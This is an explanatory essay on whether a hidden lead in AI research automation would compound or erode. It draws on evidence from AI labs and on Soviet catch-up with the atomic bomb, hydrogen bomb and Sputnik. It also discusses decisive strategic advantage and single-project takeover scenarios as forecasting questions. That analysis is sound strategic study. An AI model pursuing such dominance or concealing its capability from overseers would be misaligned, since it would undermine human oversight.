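# Whether a secret lead in automated AI research would grow or erode

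## Secret leads and automated AI research

History gives a reason to expect a secret lead in artificial intelligence (AI) research to erode, since rivals have usually copied, bought, stolen or reinvented whatever put someone else ahead. The United States closely guarded the design of its first atomic bomb, for example, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Unlike a bomb, however, an AI system that is good at AI research can work on its own successor. This difference could matter a great deal, because it gives the leading laboratory a tool for getting further ahead.

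Sytsma (2026) asks a similar question about whole economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma asks whether an early lead in advanced AI limits or reinforces itself, and complains that the debate often relies on competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one.

A *secret lead* is an advance in capability that its holder hides, fully or partly, from rivals. Usually the holder hides only part of it. After August 1945, for example, it was public knowledge that atomic bombs worked, but the United States kept secret how to make them.

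### What AI research automation covers

*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The work starts when someone has an idea, such as a new way of choosing the training data, and designs a test for it. Engineers write the code, start the experiment on a cluster of processors, and monitor it for faults and fix them. Then they evaluate the resulting model and decide whether to include the change in the next large training run, which produces a new model and often takes months.

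In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts AI R&D into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It splits these into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The group acknowledges that the scores are subjective, but the list is still a useful reminder of how much a coding test leaves out, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

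Automation has gone furthest in coding, but experiments are not far behind. By May 2026, Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In one trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The trial is good evidence that AI can run experiments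 towards a goal, but because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose a worthwhile goal.

The evidence on that point is more limited. Anthropic showed Claude models real research sessions up to a certain moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. At 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic chose both samples based on how well the researcher had done, so neither result measures overall performance. The company also says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals.

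The situation at OpenAI is similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, very little of it was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale a system up or stop it.

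### What a laboratory could hide

The most obvious thing for a company to hide is a model, which it can train and use for its own research without ever selling it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

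The interviewees gave reasons both for withholding such a model and for releasing it. In twelve interviews, the argument came up that a release would help competitors. Ten included the point that computing power is scarce and may earn a company more when used for its own research than for serving customers. On the other side, ten included the argument that a company that has to raise billions from investors cannot easily withhold its best product. The study is more useful for identifying the arguments than for estimating how likely each outcome is, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and many were recruited through publications on the subject or personal recommendation.

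A company can also sell a model while hiding the method behind it. One interviewee expected laboratories to keep their strongest model in-house and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. A rival could then test the product as much as it liked without seeing the training recipe or the larger model.

The idea of hiding the pace of one's own research is less familiar. A clear case came in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had wide access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions, so outsiders could learn roughly how fast Anthropic was moving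 but much less about why. Anthropic's August risk report also existed in two versions, and METR drew on the private one for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

A company could keep a lead secret without elaborate concealment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use AI systems that automate research internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders noticing. Anthropic observes that an agreed pause would be hard to police because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. But OpenAI publishes figures on its own use of agents and wants the law to require all such companies to report their progress, though it reserves the right to protect proprietary information.

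### How to measure a lead

If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and both travel at a steady 36 kilometres an hour, the second is 30 metres behind the first. At a steady 108 kilometres an hour, it is 90 metres behind. The distance has tripled, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on the future of AI, used a similar pair of cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* to correct one of his own arguments.

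The three seconds correspond to the *lead in months*, which is the time a rival will need to reach the leader's current position. The metres correspond to the *capability gap*, which is how much more the leader can do than the rival at a given moment. A difference is the natural way to measure the gap between cars, but a ratio is more convenient for AI. If the leader's systems do twice as much research in a week as the rival's, the capability gap is two.

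A lead in months can only be measured in hindsight. A historian can subtract the dates of two bomb tests, but a laboratory that wants to know its current lead has to forecast how fast its rival will progress, and the rival may be hiding things too. The lead can also shrink by months overnight if the rival steals the leader's latest model, even though the leader's research has not slowed.

A separate question is how big a lead would have to be to threaten everyone else. The usual term for that threshold is *decisive strategic advantage*, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Someone could have this advantage and not use it, out of caution or scruple. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it also depends on the opposition, because a technology that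 would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be nowhere near enough today.

Whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945 is debatable. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought it might have, had it been willing to attack Soviet cities with its first few bombs and build more quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. It also had a good air force, so the bombers might not have got through. The objection is fair, though it can't be tested. A country that alone has the most powerful weapon in the world may still lack a decisive strategic advantage if it has only a handful. Similarly, a secret lead in AI could be real, and even long, without giving its holder a decisive advantage.

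### Compounding and diffusion

Two forces act on a lead, and their balance decides what becomes of it.

The first is *compounding*, in which each advance raises the rate of further advances. In AI research, better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research staff, which would produce still better systems to join the staff. Older technologies have had similar loops. Better computer chips, for instance, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work the product could take over. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. The loop is also faster in software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas a better chip typically has to wait years for factories and construction.

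However, the loop may not be strong. Chan and colleagues list things that could weaken it: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the staff are. Anthropic has run into a small version of the problem. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review of it became a bottleneck.

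*Diffusion* is the spread of an advance to rivals by publication, sale, copying, staff moves, theft or independent rediscovery. Secrecy blocks some of these routes much better than others. A company can stop publishing immediately. It can also withhold a model from sale, though it would lose the income and perhaps its investors. It has less control over the knowledge its researchers take to new employers, and no control over whether a rival has the same idea independently.

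A single leaked training method speeds up all of a rival's later research, even if the leader's models stay secret, because the rival can use the method to improve the AI systems that do its research. The leader is also not alone in making compounding progress, since the laboratory in second place uses its own AI systems for research too.

### Three positions and two questions of fact

People who have thought about the problem hold three positions.

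- **Leads erode.** Rivals will imitate, steal or rediscover a hidden advance in AI soon enough that the lead shrinks, as leads in earlier technologies did.
- **Leads compound.** A laboratory that keeps its best AI systems to itself and uses them for research will pull further and further away.
- **Leads grow in capability but not in months.** Everyone's progress accelerates, so the leader may be able to do ever more than the rival at any given moment while the rival's delay stays the same or gets shorter.

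Kokotajlo has defended two of them. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a project that hoarded its discoveries could widen its lead even if the rest of the world combined was innovating faster. In the later review, he decided that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and he used the two cars to illustrate the mistake.

Theory alone does not settle which of these positions is right. Sytsma modelled two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions, because many of the relevant quantities are uncertain. In some runs, diffusion and slow investment damped the early lead and the economies converged. In others, the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The model leaves out failures of control over AI and assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so it is not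 a forecast. It does show that the disagreement depends on the size of a few quantities, two of which matter most for a secret lead in AI research.

Whether a secret lead would grow or erode depends partly on how much AI research speeds itself up. If it hardly does, AI resembles earlier technologies and their history is a fair guide. There is already some acceleration to explain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

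The other factor is how fast advances reach rivals. If a new method spreads from the leader to everyone else within weeks, even a powerful feedback loop moves them all forward at nearly the same pace. If it takes two years, the leader goes through the loop many times before anyone else can start from that method.

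## How fast rivals caught up: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik

The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is useful for measuring how long a technological lead lasts, because most of its milestones were explosions or rocket launches with exact dates. The *catch-up time* is the interval between the leader's first success and the rival's matching success. For the atomic bomb, it is the time between the two countries' first tests. For the hydrogen bomb, it is nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as a match. For satellites, where the Soviet Union went first, it is under four months, but the Soviet government had announced its plans two years before the launch.

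### The atomic bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, which was 1,505 days, or just over 49 months, later.

Soviet work had started well before 1945. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises research by the historian David Holloway, a 1940 *New York Times* article showed Soviet physicists how far American and German work had advanced. By the following year, Soviet intelligence was using spies. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* that the Soviet programme lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and that in 1943, after its revival, it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American Manhattan Project employed more than 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

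Soviet agents in Britain and America made up for some of the difference. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of a secret British study of the bomb, two months after the British scientists had finished it. Information about nuclear reactors that arrived in March 1943 probably mattered more. Reactors sustain a chain reaction in uranium, using a material such as graphite to slow the neutrons. Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite. In 1940 they had worked out that this would need enriched uranium, which they had no practical way to make. Now they learned that the Americans and the British were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. They tried uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the graphite. They also learned that such a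 reactor would turn some of its uranium into plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb.

Plutonium is hard to set off because explosives around the metal have to crush it evenly from all sides, a technique called implosion. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, which Ord dates to October 1945. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, had passed on details of the shaped explosives a month earlier. Historians are still identifying other spies. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Oscar Seborer handed over information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet atomic bomb as a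 "Sovietized" copy of the Nagasaki weapon.

The Americans also published a good deal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned a public account that would set out what they were free to discuss. The Smyth Report appeared on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Soviet readers already knew much of this and used the report mainly to check what their spies had told them. But they did learn that reactor poisoning, in which products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons and can stall it, must be an important problem. The first edition contained a sentence about it that the editors cut from the second, and Soviet analysts noticed the omission when they compared the two versions line by line.

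The Soviets probably learned more from Hiroshima than from the Smyth Report. Ord argues that one of the project's most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible. Until 6 August 1945, a government that spent a fortune on a bomb risked ending up with nothing. The bombing removed that risk, and the Soviet leadership expanded its programme at once.

The American programme had made a similar change of scale in September 1942, and it needed another 34 months to reach the Trinity test. The Soviet Union took nearly 49 months from Hiroshima to its first test, although it had a detailed description of a working bomb for almost all of that time. It took longer mainly because it was short of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, which they had bought up partly to keep it from others. A graphite reactor needs about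 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, thought the uranium the Soviets found in defeated Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

According to Wikipedia, producing pure graphite and pure uranium metal on a large scale was another serious obstacle. The first Soviet reactor started up in late 1946 and the first production reactor in mid-1948. Chemists separated the first plutonium metal in mid-1949, and the test followed within a few months, so the bomb's designers evidently did not delay it. The first American reactor had started in December 1942, so the Soviet programme was four years behind in reactors in 1946, and it was still four years behind when it tested its bomb in 1949.

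Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord reports that range, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, give a similar figure for Fuchs's information alone. The historian Richard Rhodes prefers two years, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943, before they could have read about it in the Smyth Report in August 1945. By these estimates, the Soviet Union might have tested a bomb without spies in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after Trinity.

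The uranium shortage is a reason to lean towards the lower figure. It meant that the Soviet designers had to wait until 1949 for plutonium however much they knew about implosion, so a blueprint would have saved them little time. The early information about reactors is harder to discount, because Kurchatov learned from it years in advance which materials to collect. Knowledge alone was not enough in any case, since Britain did not test a bomb until 1952 even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

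American scientists overestimated how long their lead over the Soviet Union would last, and the Soviets had an atomic bomb in 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts one estimate from 1946 that the Soviet Union would need five years, until 1951. In 1948 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, told a reporter that it would take at least another four years, and that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

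The Soviet government did not announce its test, but President Harry Truman did three weeks later. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the Americans had only just set up a system for detecting distant explosions, and that without it the test might have remained secret. The United States could then have gone on planning around a monopoly that no longer existed. That monopoly had also been weaker than it looked, since according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the country had no atomic bombs assembled and ready to use as late as 1947.

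### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, whereas an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they like. Until 1950, American work centred on Edward Teller's "classical Super", a long cylinder of liquid deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) with an atomic bomb at one end to ignite it. Calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others then showed that igniting it would take enormous amounts of tritium, a scarce and costly hydrogen isotope, and that the fuel would probably lose heat too fast to keep burning.

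Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a two-stage design that worked, and they described it in a report dated 9 March. An atomic bomb and a separate capsule of fusion fuel sit inside a heavy case, and radiation from the bomb squeezes the capsule to a very high density so that the fuel burns. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Ivy Mike, which released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). The device weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment and was not intended as a weapon.

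On 12 August 1953, 284 days after Mike, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. It was a ball of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, surrounded by chemical explosives. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had named it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. It yielded 400 kilotons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, and a bomber could carry it. If the Sloika counts as a match for Mike, the Soviet Union caught up in nine months.

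American experts usually say that the Sloika doesn't count as a hydrogen bomb. It had a single stage, and chemical explosives are too weak to compress a large mass of fusion fuel, so the design could not scale to the size of Mike. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who chaired the panel that analysed its fallout, called it "a big boosted fission weapon". The weapons designer J. Carson Mark was willing to accept the label: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" About 80% of the Sloika's energy came from fission, but Wellerstein and Geist point out that the same was true of Mike. They also think politics influenced the American view, because officials had a lot at stake in when the Soviet Union had caught up.

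In August 1953 the United States led the Soviet Union by about 25 to 1 in yield, but only the Soviet Union had a deliverable thermonuclear bomb. This Soviet advantage was limited, because the United States could already produce a Sloika-sized explosion with an ordinary fission bomb. It had tested one of several hundred kilotons on 16 November 1952, two weeks after Mike.

The first Soviet two-stage bomb, RDS-37, exploded on 22 November 1955, nearly 37 months (1,116 days) after Mike. It yielded 1.6 megatons, and its designers had set it to half its full power. But the Soviet Union was six months ahead in dropping a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft. RDS-37 was dropped this way, and the United States did not do the same until 21 May 1956, according to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*.

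Ord's table of nuclear milestones gives 1953 as the Soviet date for the fusion bomb, with a note that it is unclear which year to use. For measuring a lead, 1955 is the better choice, because the Americans' secret was the two-stage design, which the Soviets did not have in 1953.

The Soviet Union was late almost entirely because its physicists had the idea later. Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich first described a two-stage bomb in a memo of January 1954, about 34 months after Teller and Ulam's report. The Soviet Union then took about 22 months to carry out a successful test, compared with 20 months for the United States after its own report. With the atomic bomb, by contrast, Soviet physicists had the design early but spent years getting the material.

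### Whether fallout gave the design away

Hirsch and Mathews argued that the United States may have given away the idea behind the two-stage hydrogen bomb by testing one. When such a bomb explodes, the neutrons in its capsule are briefly so dense that heavy nuclei absorb one after another and turn into isotopes, and even elements, that do not occur in nature. American scientists discovered einsteinium and fermium in the debris from the Mike test. A good chemist with a sample of such debris could work out that something had compressed the fuel, and Bethe called compression the "key to the whole business".

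Bethe thought the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to analyze the debris and build a bomb. In 1960, British scientists told him that they had found the compression idea in debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given to Britain. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered it "very probable" that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come much later if the United States had not tested its own.

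The argument from timing is weak. Bethe thought the British had taken about as long as the Soviets, but De Geer (1991) dates the first successful British fusion test to 15 May 1957, less than 18 months after the Soviet explosion whose debris the British had studied. If studying debris can lead to a bomb in either 18 months or 36, the Soviets' 36 months is not evidence that they learned from debris. Bethe himself said he could not prove that they had.

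Soviet documents released since then make it look unlikely. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) was the first systematic Soviet study of American debris, and it covered the tests of spring 1954. Soviet scientists had caught a little of Mike's debris, but only in March 1953, about four months after the explosion. Its radioactivity was about half a microcurie, and Kurchatov's laboratory estimated that a thorough isotopic analysis needed about 50. To collect more debris in 1954, Soviet aircraft carried filters over the Soviet Union and China for a total of 390,000 kilometres. Sakharov and Zel'dovich had written their memo before those flights began.

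In the 1954 study, the chemists established that the American bombs were thermonuclear, but concluded that all three of the explosions they studied most closely resembled the Sloika test. The American devices were in fact two-stage bombs. So even with better samples than they ever had from Mike, the chemists missed the difference that Hirsch and Mathews thought would give the secret away.

Holloway, drawing on Goncharov's work in the Russian archives, similarly concludes that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike about how to build a bomb. But he writes that Mike and the American Bravo test of March 1954 made their work more urgent. York could therefore have been right that the American tests hastened the Soviet bomb, though mainly by adding urgency rather than through chemistry.

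Soviet spies had already obtained part of the answer. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent application for a device in which radiation from an atomic bomb heats and compresses fusion fuel. Goncharov regards it as the prototype of the Teller–Ulam design. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls a talk in which the former Soviet intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky showed sketches from the papers and said he had collected the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The memo of January 1954 came almost six years later. The Americans had the idea in their own files and took nearly five years to recognize its use.

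The rest of what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb may have done the Soviet Union more harm than good, because research stolen early can contain errors that its owner has not yet found. Bethe argued in 1952 that every important point of the American programme of 1946 had turned out to be wrong, and that anyone who followed it would fail in the same way. Soviet physicists worked on their own version of the classical Super, which they called the "tube", and did not abandon it until early 1954.

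Another theory is that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the finished two-stage design. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman proposed this in a book published around the end of 2008, and historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the Soviet documents to support it. Even after building their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. The Russian security services also never claimed credit for such a theft, although they had a motive to, since it would have embarrassed Sakharov, who had become a dissident.

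Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the idea grew out of the Sloika. Its designers had spent months trying to get more power from it and knew that chemical explosives could not compress it enough, so an atomic bomb was the obvious next thing to try. The January 1954 memo has a sketch of a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Their account is a reconstruction, and many documents are still missing, but it fits the dates better than the fallout theory or the spy theory.

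### Sputnik and the first long-range missiles

The Soviet Union was first in long-range rockets. On 21 August 1957 its R-7 made the first full-range flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile, travelling about 6,000 kilometres. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik.

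The Soviet Union announced its plan to launch satellites two years before Sputnik, though the launch still astonished many Americans. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. A few days later the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen that the Soviet Union would launch satellites too. In the summer of 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio* printed the frequencies on which the satellite would transmit, so that amateurs could listen for it. Moscow also announced the August missile flight within a week. It kept secret the satellite's launch date, the design of the rocket and the name of the chief designer, Sergei Korolev.

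The United States could respond in four months because it already had a suitable rocket. On 20 September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, the Army's Jupiter-C reached about 1,100 kilometres with a dummy fourth stage. With a live one, it might have put a satellite into orbit. But the government had assigned the satellite to a Navy project called Vanguard, which used a new rocket with fewer military associations, and had told the Army to stay out. The Army got permission to launch a satellite on 8 November 1957, after the Soviet Union had launched a second, much heavier one. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the launch pad on 6 December. The Army launched Explorer 1 on a version of the Jupiter-C 84 days after getting permission.

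Sputnik was therefore barely a secret lead. The four months mostly show how long the American government took to change its mind and use hardware it had in storage, so they are poor evidence of how quickly a rival can match an advance it lacks. The United States also remained well behind in lifting power. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and Explorer 1 about 14, because the Soviet Union had built the R-7 to carry a heavy nuclear warhead.

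The interval for missiles is longer. The American Atlas first flew its full range on 28 November 1958, 15 months after the Soviet R-7. But Ord's table dates the intercontinental missile to 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, the years in which Atlas and the R-7 entered service. The Soviet Union therefore led if the measure is a successful flight, but the United States led if it is a missile ready for war.

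### When the clock starts

The time between two rivals' successes does not always measure how quickly one responded to the other. The ideas behind the Sloika were on paper by 1949, three years before Mike, and Soviet designers were building it anyway, so the nine months between the two tests are almost no evidence of how they reacted to Mike. Atlas was likewise well under way when the R-7 flew. In AI, a laboratory that matches a competitor's new model three months after its release may have copied something, or it may have been three months behind on the same work.

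The starting date is also a choice. For the atomic bomb, it could be September 1942, when the United States committed itself in earnest. The Soviet Union made its own full commitment after Hiroshima, 35 months later. The starting date could also be the Trinity test, when the United States first had a working bomb, or Hiroshima, when everyone else found out. Trinity is the right choice for measuring how long the lead lasted, and Hiroshima for measuring how fast a rival moves once it is sure the technology works. Trinity and Hiroshima were only 21 days apart, so the choice between them makes little difference in this case.

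A laboratory might secretly use a much better AI model for a year before anyone outside was sure that it existed. A rival would make at most ordinary progress that year, and only then begin a crash programme like the one the Soviet Union began in August 1945. Adding one of the historical gaps of four years, three years or four months to the date of a public announcement would then understate the lead.

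The table uses the leader's first successful test or launch as the start.

| Starting event | Matching event | Interval | Main cause of catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 16 July 1945 | First Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949 | 49 months | Crash programme after Hiroshima, with help from espionage |
| Ivy Mike, 1 November 1952 | Sloika, 12 August 1953 (single-stage) | 9 months | A separate Soviet design, begun years before Mike |
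| Ivy Mike, 1 November 1952 | RDS-37, 22 November 1955 (two-stage) | 37 months | Probably independent discovery, made more urgent by American tests |
| R-7 full-range flight, 21 August 1957 | Atlas full-range flight, 28 November 1958 | 15 months | An American missile programme already under way |
| Sputnik 1, 4 October 1957 | Explorer 1, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | An Army rocket that already existed |

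In all these cases, people did the research for the next device, with some help from early computers. The leader's existing device could be part of its successor (a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and a missile carried Sputnik), but it couldn't help with the design. The United States had atomic bombs for four years before anyone else, but this didn't speed up its physicists' work on the hydrogen bomb. They spent those years on a design that didn't work, and having atomic bombs didn't help them discover the problem.

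The leader's first use or test also showed rivals that the technology worked. Hiroshima removed the Soviet government's doubts about the atomic bomb. The Mike hydrogen bomb test scattered debris around the world, and although Soviet scientists could not work out the design from it, they knew that the Americans had set off an enormous explosion. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. An AI model kept for internal research gives rivals no comparable signal.

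## The case that secret leads erode

The Soviet Union caught up on the atomic bomb with the help of spies, captured German uranium and an all-out effort after Hiroshima. People who expect secret leads to erode think the gap would still have closed, only somewhat later, if any one of these had been missing. They believe rivals catch up for general reasons that also apply to AI.

### Why rivals tend to catch up

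The first developer of a method pays for the experiments that fail. A rival who learns that the method works no longer has to wonder whether it is worth the money, and one who also learns roughly how it works can skip many of those failed experiments. But in a 1981 study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, by the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues, imitators still spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a rival who starts from nothing on the day a two-year project succeeds would need about 17 months to catch up.

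Researchers who read the same papers and use the same equipment tend to work on the same problems, so several rival groups are often close to an answer at once. If the second group would find it unaided six months after the first, even perfect secrecy gives the first group only a six-month lead.

The economist Robin Hanson set out many of these reasons in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thought a single AI project might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson listed factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological contest finishes. Leaks reduce the winner's lead because others copy the best design, and shared standards make a leaked design easier to use. Where firms buy from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too.

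More competitors also means a smaller gap between first and second place, though a larger one between first place and the average. If each laboratory's result is a random draw from the same bell curve, the better of two laboratories leads by an average of 1.13 standard deviations, while the best of ten leads the second best by only 0.54.

Laggards can also pool their efforts. Hanson suggested that developers who feared being left behind could buy shares in one another or exchange certain kinds of information. But every new member of such an alliance is another possible leak, and a leader that learns the alliance's secrets while keeping its own can use both.

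Even a clear winner may gain little lasting power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who grew rich from electricity without making America dominant. Today every developed country has electricity. But Edison sold his inventions, so the example shows how commerce spreads a technology and is weaker evidence about a lead that its holder hides.

### One project against the rest of the world

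Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would develop tools that helped improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 gave a public demonstration that included the mouse and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Engelbart had seen the main ideas years before almost anyone else, but they had not made his team radically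 more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart didn't hide his work, so the case is better evidence about whether a lead compounds than about whether secrecy preserves it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the work of making tools. But he accepted Hanson's point that a project gets most of its progress from outside. Suppose a project makes a share *s* of the progress it uses, and its private tools speed up its own staff by a factor of *b*. If outside progress continues as before, the project moves at 1 − *s* + *sb* times its old speed. In Yudkowsky's example, *s* is 1% and the tools make the staff 50% more productive, so the project speeds up by 0.5%. If *s* were 50% and the tools made the staff five times as productive, the project would move three times as fast.

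So a lot depends on *s*, which Hanson expected to stay small. He thought futurists underestimated how much each part of a modern economy relies on advances made elsewhere, and he called their visions of self-sufficient projects "dreams of autarky". He also doubted that AI contained enough big discoveries for one team to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that was far too little for a tiny project to overtake the world.

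*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from a later book in which Hanson returned to the subject. He wrote that believers in a sudden takeover have to assume that a powerful set of innovations is waiting to be found, and that the team that finds it can keep it secret for as long as it needs to. He gave fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

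Part of Hanson's argument has held up poorly. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Today's language models learn mostly from huge quantities of ordinary text, and their design is fairly simple. But that design spread as he would have predicted. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in 2017, and Google's competitors adopted it.

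A more serious limitation is that Hanson was arguing against the idea that a small team with tiny resources could out-invent the world. The leading AI companies are not small, and one of them only needs to be ahead of the second-place company to have a lead worth hiding.

### Slightly worse versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will usually build that version first. Before any AI can do all of AI research, there should therefore be AI that does most of it, or does it less well. That AI would already be speeding up the economy and strengthening armies. The first company to fully automate its research would have competitors that had already automated nearly all of theirs.

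Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* gives a reader's reconstruction of why Christiano does not expect a single winner. The runners-up have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they can defend themselves fairly well. They soon reach the leader's current level, but by then the leader has advanced further. On this account, the leader could stay in front indefinitely without ever getting far enough ahead to dominate.

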